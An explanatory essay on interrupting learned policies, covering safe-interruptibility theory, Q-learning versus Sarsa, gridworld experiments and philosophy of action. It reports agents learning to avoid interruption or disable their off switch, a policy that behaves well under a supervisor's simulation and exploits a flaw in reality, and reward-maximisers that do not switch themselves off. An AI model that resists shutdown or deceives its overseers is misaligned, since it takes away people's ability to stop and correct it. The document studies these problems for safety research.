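# Can Learned Policies Without an Explicit Self-Model Be Reliably Interrupted?

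## What does it mean to interrupt a learned policy, and what is a self-model?

In machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what an agent observes, and sometimes what it remembers, to its next action. A learned policy is produced by training rather than written by hand. Such policies control robot arms, drones and software agents, and people sometimes need to interrupt them, which means stopping them partway through a task. An explicit self-model is a representation of the agent's own goals, actions or state that the agent can use for purposes beyond the task, such as predicting its next action or reporting its current one. The usual ways of training a policy do not require a self-model. Whether people can reliably interrupt a policy that lacks one is partly an engineering question and partly an old question about the mind, namely whether an agent has to know what it is doing in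 order to stop.

### Two ways to train a policy

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong write a policy as π(aₜ | h₍<t₎), the probability of taking action a at time t given the history h of the agent's earlier actions and observations. The agent draws an action from this distribution, the environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a numerical reward at each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones. A designer who wants a bottle on a rack might set the reward to 1 when the bottle stands there and 0 otherwise.

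Imitation learning does not use a reward. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and the recordings become pairs of observations and actions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes training as fitting the policy to the expert's conditional distribution, which is how likely the expert was to take each action given what the robot could see. The paper's simulation experiments use 200 or more demonstrations, depending on the task.

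A reinforcement learner learns from the consequences of its actions, so stopping it during training can change which behaviour is rewarded. An imitation learner copies its demonstrators, so if none of them ever stopped partway through a task on a spoken command, the recordings contain no example of doing so.

### What "interruptible" can mean

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a bottle of wine across a table towards a rack. It runs on a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Someone says "stop" when the arm is halfway across.

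That person may also have a button that makes the arm's controller ignore the policy's commands and lock the joints. This is an override, an interruption imposed from outside that blocks or replaces the policy's actions regardless of what the policy computes. Orseau and Armstrong model it as a separate policy that temporarily takes over the agent's behaviour. Whether an override works depends on the wiring, the delay and who can reach the button.

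With compliance, by contrast, the policy receives the word "stop" as an input and has to produce the stopping behaviour itself. Whether it stops depends on how it was trained to respond to that input.

A safe state is a condition in which the system can stay halted without causing harm, and it varies with the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, examined policies trained to suppress a bottle-placing task and found that some left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle. A score that counts only unfinished tasks gives dropping the bottle the same credit as holding it steady. Liu and colleagues teach their robot to hold still, but only after a scripted hold has passed a check on that task. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*,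 simulate a drone that flies at constant ground speed, and an override can change only how fast it turns. The drone cannot stop in place, so its safety depends on where the override steers it.

Handback is the return of control to the policy after an override, as when somebody releases the button. Conrad and colleagues treat the policy's reliability from that moment on as part of the safety problem. An arm could lock its joints perfectly and keep hold of the bottle during the override, but then, once the policy resumes, swing into the hand of a person who had leaned in to look.

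A further condition is safe interruptibility, which means that interruptions during learning do not bias what the agent finally learns to do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, asks for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". An arm that had learned to carry its bottles along the far edge of the table, away from the person with the button, would not be safely interruptible even if every press of the button worked.

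### A scale of self-representation

"Self-model" has more than one meaning. In robotics it often refers to a model of the body, which predicts where the joints will be after a movement. *Dual policy as self-model for planning* (Yoo, de la Torre and Yang, 2023) uses it for a model of the agent's own choices. An agent that plans has to simulate future situations, and the self-model supplies the actions the agent would probably take in them. The paper compares three agents. The simplest has one policy network and acts directly on what it observes. The second uses its policy network both to act and to generate candidate actions inside the simulation. The third has a separate network that learns to predict the agent's past actions. The same network can therefore be a plain policy in one agent and a self-model in another, depending on whether the agent uses it only to act.

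In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues gave the agents a reflex that froze them whenever a predator came too close. The agent with the separate self-model reached its goal in about 81% of episodes, against 72% for the agent that reused its policy and 42% for the one that did not plan. Their explanation is that the policy network does not contain the reflex, so a simulation built on it predicts movement when the agent will actually stand still. With a reflex to flee, the agent with the separate self-model did worse than the other two, 93% against 98%. The freeze reflex resembles an override because something other than the policy determines the action. An agent that can predict when it will be stopped can plan around it, which helps it reach its goal but is less desirable when a person has decided to stop it.

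Other agents are trained to describe themselves. The agent in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) learns a causal model of itself by passing messages to itself across time, and uses that model to explain its own behaviour.

The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner describe degrees of explicit knowledge that fall short of an explicit self-model. In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) propose that a system represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. Supporting facts that must also hold, but have no state of their own, remain implicit. *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, also by Dienes and Perner, illustrates this with a device that goes into one state when a cat stands before its sensors and another when a dog does. The device represents the difference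 between cat and dog explicitly, but it represents only implicitly that *this* animal is the cat, because nothing in the device changes to mark it. Knowledge can become more explicit by degrees, starting with the content alone, then adding the attitude towards it (knowing or wanting), and then the self that has the attitude.

By this test, a robot policy explicitly represents the bottle's destination if its activations differ depending on whether the bottle is going to the rack or the sink. A stricter test is more useful for interruption, because it matters whether the agent can use that information for anything besides taking the bottle there.

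| Level | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No internal state carries information about the agent's goal or current activity | A thermostat |
| Implicit | Such information shapes behaviour and an observer can read it out, but the agent cannot use it separately from that behaviour | A recurrent policy |
| Explicit | The agent can use the information for other purposes | A planner with a stored goal |
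| Second-order | The agent represents one of its own representations or mental states | A person, some of the time |

Some of these placements are arguable. A thermostat with a dial might belong one level higher, since anyone can read the wanted temperature off the dial. The place of a memoryless policy, which acts only on the latest observation, depends on how it is built. A lookup table belongs beside the thermostat, but a large network that turns images into motor commands may compute a representation of the object it is about to grasp. A linear probe (a simple linear model fitted to the network's activations to test what information they hold) might detect that representation. Only experiments on each network can show whether it has one.

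A recurrent policy carries an internal memory, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. Conrad and colleagues decoded facts about the task from their drone policy's hidden state, though the policy uses that state only to steer.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that stores its goal in a variable separate from its internal state and uses both to choose actions. A planner can check a plan against a goal stored this way, or drop the goal, but it need not represent *that it has* the goal. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the content is in a "goal box", and it counts as wanted only because of how the system uses the box. A person carrying the bottle can also think "I am taking this to the rack", although people often carry things without having such a thought.

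### Why a memoryless policy has no commitment to break

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, note that memoryless policies are optimal when the agent can observe everything relevant, but that it otherwise needs some form of memory. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation oₜ, not on the history h₍<t₎, so π(aₜ | h₍<t₎) reduces to π(aₜ | oₜ).

Two histories can end in exactly the same camera image. In one, the arm has been carrying the bottle towards the rack for three seconds. In the other, somebody has just placed the bottle in the gripper at that spot. The policy assigns the same probabilities to its next action in both cases, so nothing inside it corresponds to being partway through a task. It chooses afresh at every step, and an onlooker sees the choices as a single act of carrying. If a commitment is an inner state that persists and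 pushes towards completion, this policy has no commitment for an interruption to break.

One convenient consequence is that if something blocks the arm for ten seconds but leaves the scene unchanged, the policy continues exactly as it would have without the interruption. Conrad and colleagues reason the same way about aircraft. They class short-range collision avoidance by networks without memory as unaffected by interruption, because the system can work out a new manoeuvre from current traffic estimates. They base this classification on principle and did not test it.

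A policy with no commitment to carrying also has no commitment to stopping. If "stop" appears in the input only for a moment, the arm halts for that moment and then continues to the rack. To keep it halted, something outside the policy must keep "stop" in the input or keep blocking the actions, unless the halt has changed the scene into one where the policy stays still anyway.

Real systems are seldom this pure, and they can commit to actions in several ways. One is the action chunk, a short sequence of actions that a policy outputs at once and carries out before taking a new observation. Zeng and colleagues report that these chunks last up to half a second or a second in leading work, during which a new instruction has no effect. They attribute the benefit of chunking mainly to the demonstrators' reliance on memory and other information that is missing from a policy that receives only the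 last frame or two. Once they gave the policy a long enough history, the versions that took new observations most often performed best. A policy with more memory can therefore do without chunks.

Memory can also affect how a policy behaves after an interruption. While a pilot or a safety system overrides a recurrent drone policy, the policy's proposed actions are not executed, but its hidden state keeps updating on what the drone observes as the pilot or safety system flies it. When the policy regains control, it resumes from that updated hidden state.

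Memory stored in the environment is the easiest route to overlook. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as a present observation that guarantees some different observation in the past. The folded corner of a page, for example, shows that the page was once flat. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next. In their navigation experiments, a simple learner that could see the shortest path marked out collected more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than one that could not see the path did with 64. *Learning Policies with External Memory* makes this effect a design principle by having the agent alter what it will later perceive so that a memoryless policy does well.

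A policy may also pick up an unfinished task from the physical scene, such as a bottle held in a closed gripper halfway to the rack. Liu and colleagues let an ordinary policy begin a task and then switched control to policies trained to suppress it. When the task was to turn on a stove, some of those policies left the stove off if they ran from the beginning, but turned it on in every episode in which they took over midway. They had no memory of the first half, so they must have been responding to the positions of the arm and the objects. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), all six robot policies tested started moving in every episode even when the instruction was empty, and five of them often completed a task that the instruction had not specified. Since a scene can start behaviour without a request, it is plausible that a scene can also keep behaviour going despite a request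 to stop.

### Two opposed theses

According to the representation thesis, an agent cannot interrupt what it does not represent. Dienes and Perner give this thesis a psychological basis. In their view, an action is voluntary because the agent has a second-order thought that it is intending the action. They also distinguish two kinds of control over behaviour. In vehicle control, the agent performs the action most strongly associated with the present circumstances. In content control, a representation of what the situation requires determines the action. They argue that suppressing a habitual response to do something new takes content control. For example, a driver going to the supermarket on a road that is also the way home will end up at home unless they keep the new destination in mind at the crucial junction. The stove experiment looks much like vehicle control.

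However, their own evidence supports a weaker thesis than the slogan. When a hypnotist tells susceptible people under hypnosis to count without the number 4, they leave it out while denying that they are doing anything strange. They inhibit a strong habit without the second-order thought. They apparently still need an explicit representation of the required behaviour, but this is a more modest requirement than a self-model.

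The opposing thesis is that stopping needs no self-knowledge. This is plainly true for overrides, since unplugging a thermostat stops it. Defenders of the thesis can extend it to compliance, because stopping on request means mapping one more input to one more action, and training can supply that mapping. The method of Liu and colleagues is consistent with this view. They pair images from all stages of a forbidden task with commands that keep the arm still and the gripper unchanged, and nothing in those training targets refers to a goal or an intention.

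The main question is how far such a mapping generalizes. A policy that has learned to hold still while carrying bottles may not respond usefully to "stop" while pouring from one. An agent that explicitly represents its current activity could, in principle, cancel any activity with the same operation, including one it has never had to stop before. If the representation thesis is right, policies without a self-model should stop well in familiar situations and badly in new ones, and adding an explicit representation of the current goal should fix the failures. If stopping needs no self-knowledge, broader training should fix them just as well, and agents that can describe what they are doing should be no easier to stop than agents that cannot.

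## Can a learner with no model of itself still learn to avoid interruption?

Even a very simple learner with no model of itself can learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back indoors. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so the average reward for going outside falls and the robot has more incentive to stay in and sort. Nobody wanted this outcome, and the designer's reward function was correct, but the learner cannot distinguish a rescue from any other feature of the outdoors. The robot can learn to stay inside without representing the person, the shutdown or itself.

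### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong begin by treating an interruption as a change to the agent's behaviour, and not as an event in its surroundings. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when somebody has pressed the button, or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ supplies the actions during the interruption, such as stepping back or holding still.
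- The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits how likely an interruption is to take effect at step t. The actual probability is θₜ · I(h₍<t₎).

Together they turn any policy π, which the paper calls the base policy, into an interruptible one:

INT(π)(aₜ | h₍<t₎) = θₜ I(h₍<t₎) πᴵᴺᵀ(aₜ | h₍<t₎) + (1 − θₜ I(h₍<t₎)) π(aₜ | h₍<t₎)

If someone has pressed the button (I = 1) and θₜ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy on that step with probability 0.9 and its own policy otherwise.

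The bound is there because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation may never learn what its other actions there would have led to. So although an operator would like the button to work every time, θₜ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures that follow the same history, which the agent produced while people were interrupting it. In both futures, nobody interrupts the agent from time t onwards. It follows the optimal policy in one and its base policy in the other. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which the difference in value between the two futures shrinks to zero. (A weaker version requires only the average difference to shrink to zero.) An agent that meets this definition still loses reward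 whenever someone interrupts it, but in the long run the loss does not change what it chooses to do.

### The two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use a very small environment to show that the policy that earns the most reward under interruption can fail the definition. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. In state s₁, action a earns 1 and leads to state s₂, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, action a also earns 1, but an interruption there forces action b, which earns 0.

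Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always choosing b in s₁ is worth 0.9 times as much, or 1.8, so a is better.

With interruptions, the agent that chooses a still collects the first reward of 1. The second reward, which the discount has cut to 0.5, arrives only with probability 1 − θ. Suppose, generously, that no interruption ever happens after that. The remaining rewards are then worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, and the total is

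1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2.

At θ = 0.5 this comes to 1.75, which overstates the true value because it ignores later interruptions. The agent that always chooses b never enters s₂, so it is never interrupted and still collects 1.8. Even with this overestimate, avoiding s₂ yields more reward once θ exceeds 0.4, and the definition requires θ to approach 1. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives will therefore stay in s₁, and its reward will remain 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum instead of converging to it.

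### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond differently to this environment. Both keep a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, which estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. The two-state example needs four entries. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. After each step it moves one entry towards a new estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far.

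Q-learning: Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)], with the maximum over all actions a′

Sarsa: Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

The Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state, whether or not the agent takes the corresponding action. Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forces that action.

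Suppose interruptions occur half the time in s₂. No state is worth more than 2, so under Sarsa the entry for a in s₂ is at most 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the entry for b there is at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Sarsa's update for choosing a in s₁ uses each of these entries about half the time, so the entry for a in s₁ settles at no more than 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The entry for b in s₁ settles at 1.8. The learner therefore stays in s₁, where nobody can interrupt it. It does so only because one number in its table is slightly larger than another, and no entry refers to a button, a person or the learner.

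A Q-learner with the same experience learns different values. It uses the larger of the two entries for s₂, so choosing a in s₁ is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, more than the 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b. The forced actions affect only the entry for b in s₂, which was low anyway. The agent keeps going into s₂, where people continue to interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the general result that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their repaired version, Safe Sarsa, replaces aₜ₊₁ in the update with a fresh action a′ drawn from the base policy, so the agent updates its table as if it had not been interrupted.

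Some repairs that look just as simple do not work, such as deleting every training episode that contains an interruption. A LessWrong post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives a counterexample with two actions, one worth γ/3 and the other γ/2. The worse action sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs. Deleting those episodes leaves only the action's good outcomes in the data, so its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3. The learner then switches to it and is interrupted more often than before.

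Another proposal, *Enter the Matrix* (2017), is to move the interrupted agent into a simulation where it keeps acting and collecting reward, so it never registers a loss. The simulation must be good enough to stand in for the real task.

### What the proofs assume

The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa hold when the environment has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that handles wine bottles cannot get from every state to every other, because it cannot make a smashed bottle whole again. If it uses a camera, it also has too many possible states to keep revisiting each one.

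The need for unlimited exploration also limits how quickly the button can become reliable. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the probability θ that an interruption takes effect is 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, interruptions would still fail 1% of the time after 10,000 visits. A smaller c′ lowers the failure rate sooner but slows exploration. According to later work on multiple agents, such schedules guard against the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt at every step, and a faster schedule may be enough in practice.

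"Safely Interruptible Agents" also extends the result beyond tabular learners. It considers an idealized agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, and proves that a modified version is safely interruptible in the weaker, average sense. This answers a worry that any sufficiently capable reward-maximizer must resist being shut down. The proof uses θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so with natural logarithms about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps.

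None of this matters for a policy that has finished learning. Orseau and Armstrong note that a designer can train an agent to the optimum without interruptions and then apply the interruption operator, and the resulting agent is safely interruptible. The difficulty arises when people need to interrupt an agent that is still learning.

### The off-switch test of 2017

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested the theory in an early experiment with neural networks. The agent walks across a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. Episodes last at most 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the path longer.

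The researchers trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning. A2C is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table or network of values. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. A2C's network had two hidden layers of 100 units and no memory. A memoryless policy can therefore learn to disable its own off switch, even though, by the previous section's argument, it has no commitment to break.

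Rainbow's good behaviour depended on how the code recorded interrupted moves. During an interruption, the environment replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up". The researchers had to change the code so that Rainbow updated its estimate for "up", the move that took place. Otherwise it would have learned that moving left in the corridor leads nowhere. The two-state example has the same weakness. If the learner assigns the reward of 0 to a, the action it chose, instead of b, the action the interruption forced, Q-learning loses its protection against learning to avoid interruption.

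### Which algorithms adapt to interruptions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy methods does not correctly separate learners that learn to avoid interruption from those that do not, although the gridworld result naturally suggested it. Off-policy methods can learn about one policy while following another, whereas on-policy methods learn about the policy they follow.

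Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual description of an environment. It gives the probability that action a takes place when the agent has policy π and is in state s. The function can describe a person with a button, a filter that blocks certain actions, or a worn motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to step in. They distinguish the virtual policy, which the agent has learned, from the empirical policy, which describes the actions that occur after modification.

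In this model, whether an algorithm adapts to modifications depends on the equation it tries to satisfy. Q-learning's equation does not include P_A, so the algorithm converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the learned policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and it also does not adapt to modifications. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place and does adapt. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so the older distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms does not predict which ones adapt.

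Evolution strategies adapt the most. They test variants of a policy and favour those that collect more total reward, without using an equation about individual steps. This can favour variants that reach states where modifications are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch, as well as variants whose policy does not trigger the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive only to reach states where modifications are rarer.

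Langlois and Everitt tested this in an environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task properly or exploit the flaw for one extra point. Proper completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, with a penalty of 3 points. The table gives the results for this environment and for slightly modified versions of two gridworlds.

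| Algorithm | Where it works | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the oversight environment, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept attempting the exploit even though the supervisor caught them every time. Evolution strategies found the policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. This policy only selects an action in each of three states and contains no model of the supervisor or of itself, though an onlooker would say it deceives the supervisor. In the off-switch environment, by contrast,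 individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, which the authors attribute to a fixed learning rate.

The whisky column shows a drawback of disregarding modifications. In that gridworld, the agent can drink from a bottle on its way, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. A Q-learning agent drinks because it estimates the value of the rest of the route as if it could still choose every move. For the same reason, a robot trained this way would not learn to protect a motor whose failure would distort its movements. No algorithm in the table behaves as intended in both gridworlds.

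A designer can get both right by deciding what counts as a modified action and what counts as part of the environment, but this is risky. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that both theories deal with forced actions and do not include a shutdown state, and this difference matters during training. If the warehouse robot's records show only that it went outside and was then indoors with no reward, Q-learning will treat the interruption as part of the environment, and the robot will learn to stay inside.

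### Policy-gradient methods

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which improve a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. This question has become more important because policy-gradient methods now underlie many applications of reinforcement learning, including game playing, as *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) observes. PPO is a widely used policy-gradient method.

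In its simplest form, a policy-gradient update changes the policy's parameters w by

w ← w + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Gₜ is the discounted reward that the agent collected from step t onwards. The gradient term points in the direction that makes action aₜ more likely, and Gₜ determines how far to go. Actions that precede high returns therefore gain probability at the expense of others.

Interruptions that reduce reward also reduce Gₜ. In the two-state example with θ = 0.5, choosing a in s₁ leads to a lower average return than choosing b, so training shifts probability towards b. The simple update is therefore closer to Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies than to Q-learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes policy gradient as not safely interruptible, and its A2C result is consistent with this. Langlois and Everitt prove that black-box policy search, which includes evolution strategies,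 adapts to modifications, but they do not analyse policy gradient by name. There still appears to be no theorem for policy gradient comparable to the one for Q-learning.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) includes a related calculation for a learner in a small simulated world. The learner can bring water to thirsty people or pursue its own task. A supervisor checks each action the learner proposes and replaces harmful ones with the correct action. In one variant, the learner can remove the supervisor during training. Balogh derives how small the reward for caring about others must be, relative to the reward for the learner's own task, before the learner removes the supervisor. The derivation applies to one small world, so it does not provide the missing theorem.

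The available repairs are partial. The basic update assumes that the policy being trained produced the data, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that data from a different policy bias the gradient. A standard correction weights each step by the recorded action's probability under the learned policy, divided by its probability under the policy that was in control. According to *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), the simple per-step version corrects the choice of action but not, in general, the mix of states the agent visits. Later interruptions also still lower Gₜ under this correction. Leaving overridden steps out of the update would remove the forced actions, but with plain returns, an override would still lower the returns for the steps before it.

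Virtual Sarsa suggests a better repair. Many policy-gradient methods replace Gₜ with the output of a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each action. If designers trained the critic on next actions drawn from the policy, even when an interruption forced a different action, its estimates should leave out the reward lost to interruptions. The argument holds when values are stored in a table, but neural networks generalize between states, and a proof would have to account for that.

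### Training robots to avoid the stop button

Some robot-learning methods deliberately train policies to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots whose true reward nobody has written down. A person watches and presses an emergency stop when something bad happens, and the learner receives −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. The starting policy often comes from imitation learning, and this later training can give it an incentive to avoid the stop button.

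Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is already correct and that the agent should learn nothing about the task from being interrupted. In intervention learning, interruptions are the main evidence of what the person wants. Whether avoiding them leads to good behaviour depends on how much they reveal. If the person stops the agent whenever it departs from what an expert would do, it can avoid all interruptions only by acting as the expert would. But if the person stops it only for one particular mistake, many useless policies avoid interruption equally well.

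In a simulated landing task, for instance, the intervention prevented a craft from descending too fast near the ground. A method that only minimized interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues got the craft to land by adding a penalty for straying from the starting policy. The penalty works because the starting policy already contains some information about the task. It does not remove the incentive to avoid the stop, so if a person later pressed the button for an unrelated reason, such as a child walking into the room, they would be using a signal the robot had learned to prevent.

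### Several learners at once

Interruptions can also bias agents that nobody interrupts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn from a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his brakes still work.

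The original definition does not fit settings with several learning agents, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. The paper's definition instead requires that interruptions leave enough exploration and do not affect how the agents update their tables. Agents that observe everyone's actions satisfy it with rules such as Q-learning. Agents that observe only their own actions can fail even in a game with a single state, because they learn the others' interrupted behaviour as if it were normal. If they can detect interruptions, removing the interrupted observations from the data solves the problem. This is safer than deleting whole episodes, because the paper proves that the remaining observations have the same transition probabilities as they would without interruptions.

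### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that the stop works. In the formula for INT(π), an interruption that takes effect replaces the agent's action by definition, so the formula does not account for physical failures such as a severed cable. Orseau and Armstrong treat I and θ as parts of the agent, and they describe what happens after someone presses the button, not whether anyone manages to press it. The designers also supply the interruption policy, and the definition does not require it to bring the system into a safe state. Conrad and colleagues add that this line of work studies what the agent learns from interruptions during training, not interruptions of a finished policy in use.

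Safe interruptibility also does not require compliance, because the signal to stop goes to the initiation function and the base policy does not have to respond to it. A safely interruptible policy approaches the behaviour that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. If someone disconnected the override and said "stop" to an arm trained this way, the theory would give no reason to expect it to stop.

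Giving an agent an "off" action does not by itself make it comply with a request to switch off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent which maximizes expected reward will not switch itself off when continuing has a higher expected reward. If being off earns no further reward, the agent will keep running whenever it expects a positive total reward from continuing. The proof does not depend on whether the agent has a self-model. To get compliance, designers have to change the reward or train the agent's response to the request directly.

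Orseau and Armstrong also mention interruptions that the agent can expect, which their approach does not cover. An operator might stop the agent for an hour at two every morning, or warn it in advance. The agent should not resist, but it should arrange its work so that the pause does little damage, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. Q-learning's indifference is a drawback here, because an agent that disregards interruptions has no reason to put down a bottle it is carrying before one arrives.

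## Does stopping a skilled action require representing it?

The theorems on safe interruptibility do not cover compliance, which depends on how the agent responds to a request. Philosophers of action have long disagreed about how much an agent must know about its own behaviour to control it, and many of their examples involve people doing familiar things without much thought.

Suppose a waiter is pouring wine and chatting when the guest says "stop". To comply, the waiter might have to represent the request, the pouring, or his own intention to pour. First-order representations are enough for the request and the pouring, which are events in the world, but representing the intention takes a second-order representation because an intention is a mental state. "Knowing what one is doing" can mean representing either the pouring or the intention, and showing that the waiter must represent the pouring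 does not show that he must represent the intention.

### Guidance

On causal theories of action, flipping a light switch is intentional because the right mental states cause it, such as a desire to light the room and a belief that flipping the switch will do so. Donald Davidson, who gave the theory its classic form, also described a problem case for it. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and realizes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip fails. The right desire and belief caused his hand to open, yet he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that the climber lacks control. The case also bears on stopping, since the climber represents the goal and the means but still cannot keep his hand closed.

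Harry Frankfurt's alternative, in "The Problem of Action" (1978), is that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it occurs, whatever came before it. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The driver still guides the car's movement, because the driver is prepared to intervene and is in a position to do so fairly effectively. This would not be true if the driver were asleep, and so not prepared to intervene, or if the brakes and steering had failed, leaving even a prepared driver unable to do anything.

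Guidance is therefore a capacity that an agent may never use. Di Nucci points out that this keeps the account from being circular, because if controlling a movement were itself an action, the theory would be explaining action in terms of action. He suggests that the capacity might consist of dispositions, which an agent can have without ever showing them, as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. So a long record of uninterrupted driving is weak evidence about whether the driver could have stopped.

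Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour does not imply that anyone who guides an action can stop it. He calls behaviour purposive when some mechanism is ready to compensate for whatever would interfere with it, which tends to ensure that the behaviour is accomplished. If somebody jogs the waiter's elbow, he steadies the bottle and goes on pouring. This readiness to compensate makes an action harder to interrupt. Di Nucci describes guidance more broadly, as a capacity for intervention, correction and inhibition, and the capacity for inhibition would let the waiter stop.

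Guidance requires little representation. The agent must be sensitive to how the movement is going, but Frankfurt denies that guidance depends on the higher faculties of human beings. In his example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. Frankfurt holds that the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to it is the same for spiders and people, so an account of it cannot use concepts that do not apply to spiders. If he is right, an agent can guide an action without a second-order representation. His argument does not cover requests, because spiders do not receive them.

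### Practical knowledge

Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intentional action, in *Intention* (1957), requires more of the agent. *Questions about intentional action* (2009) lists two of her marks of intentional action: the question "Why?", in the relevant sense, applies to it, and the agent can know without observation what they are doing. The waiter does not have to watch his hand to know that he is pouring. If he answers "Why are you pouring?" with "I was not aware I was doing that", he rejects the question, and the pouring was not intentional. How widely intentional action extends depends on the standard. *Questions about intentional action* notes that spiders act intentionally if guidance is enough, but not if the agent must act self-consciously and deliberately.

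Practical knowledge has the form "I am pouring wine". It represents the ongoing action and the person doing it, but not an intention. Anscombe's argument therefore supports the claim that the agent needs a first-order representation of the action, but leaves open whether the agent also needs a second-order one.

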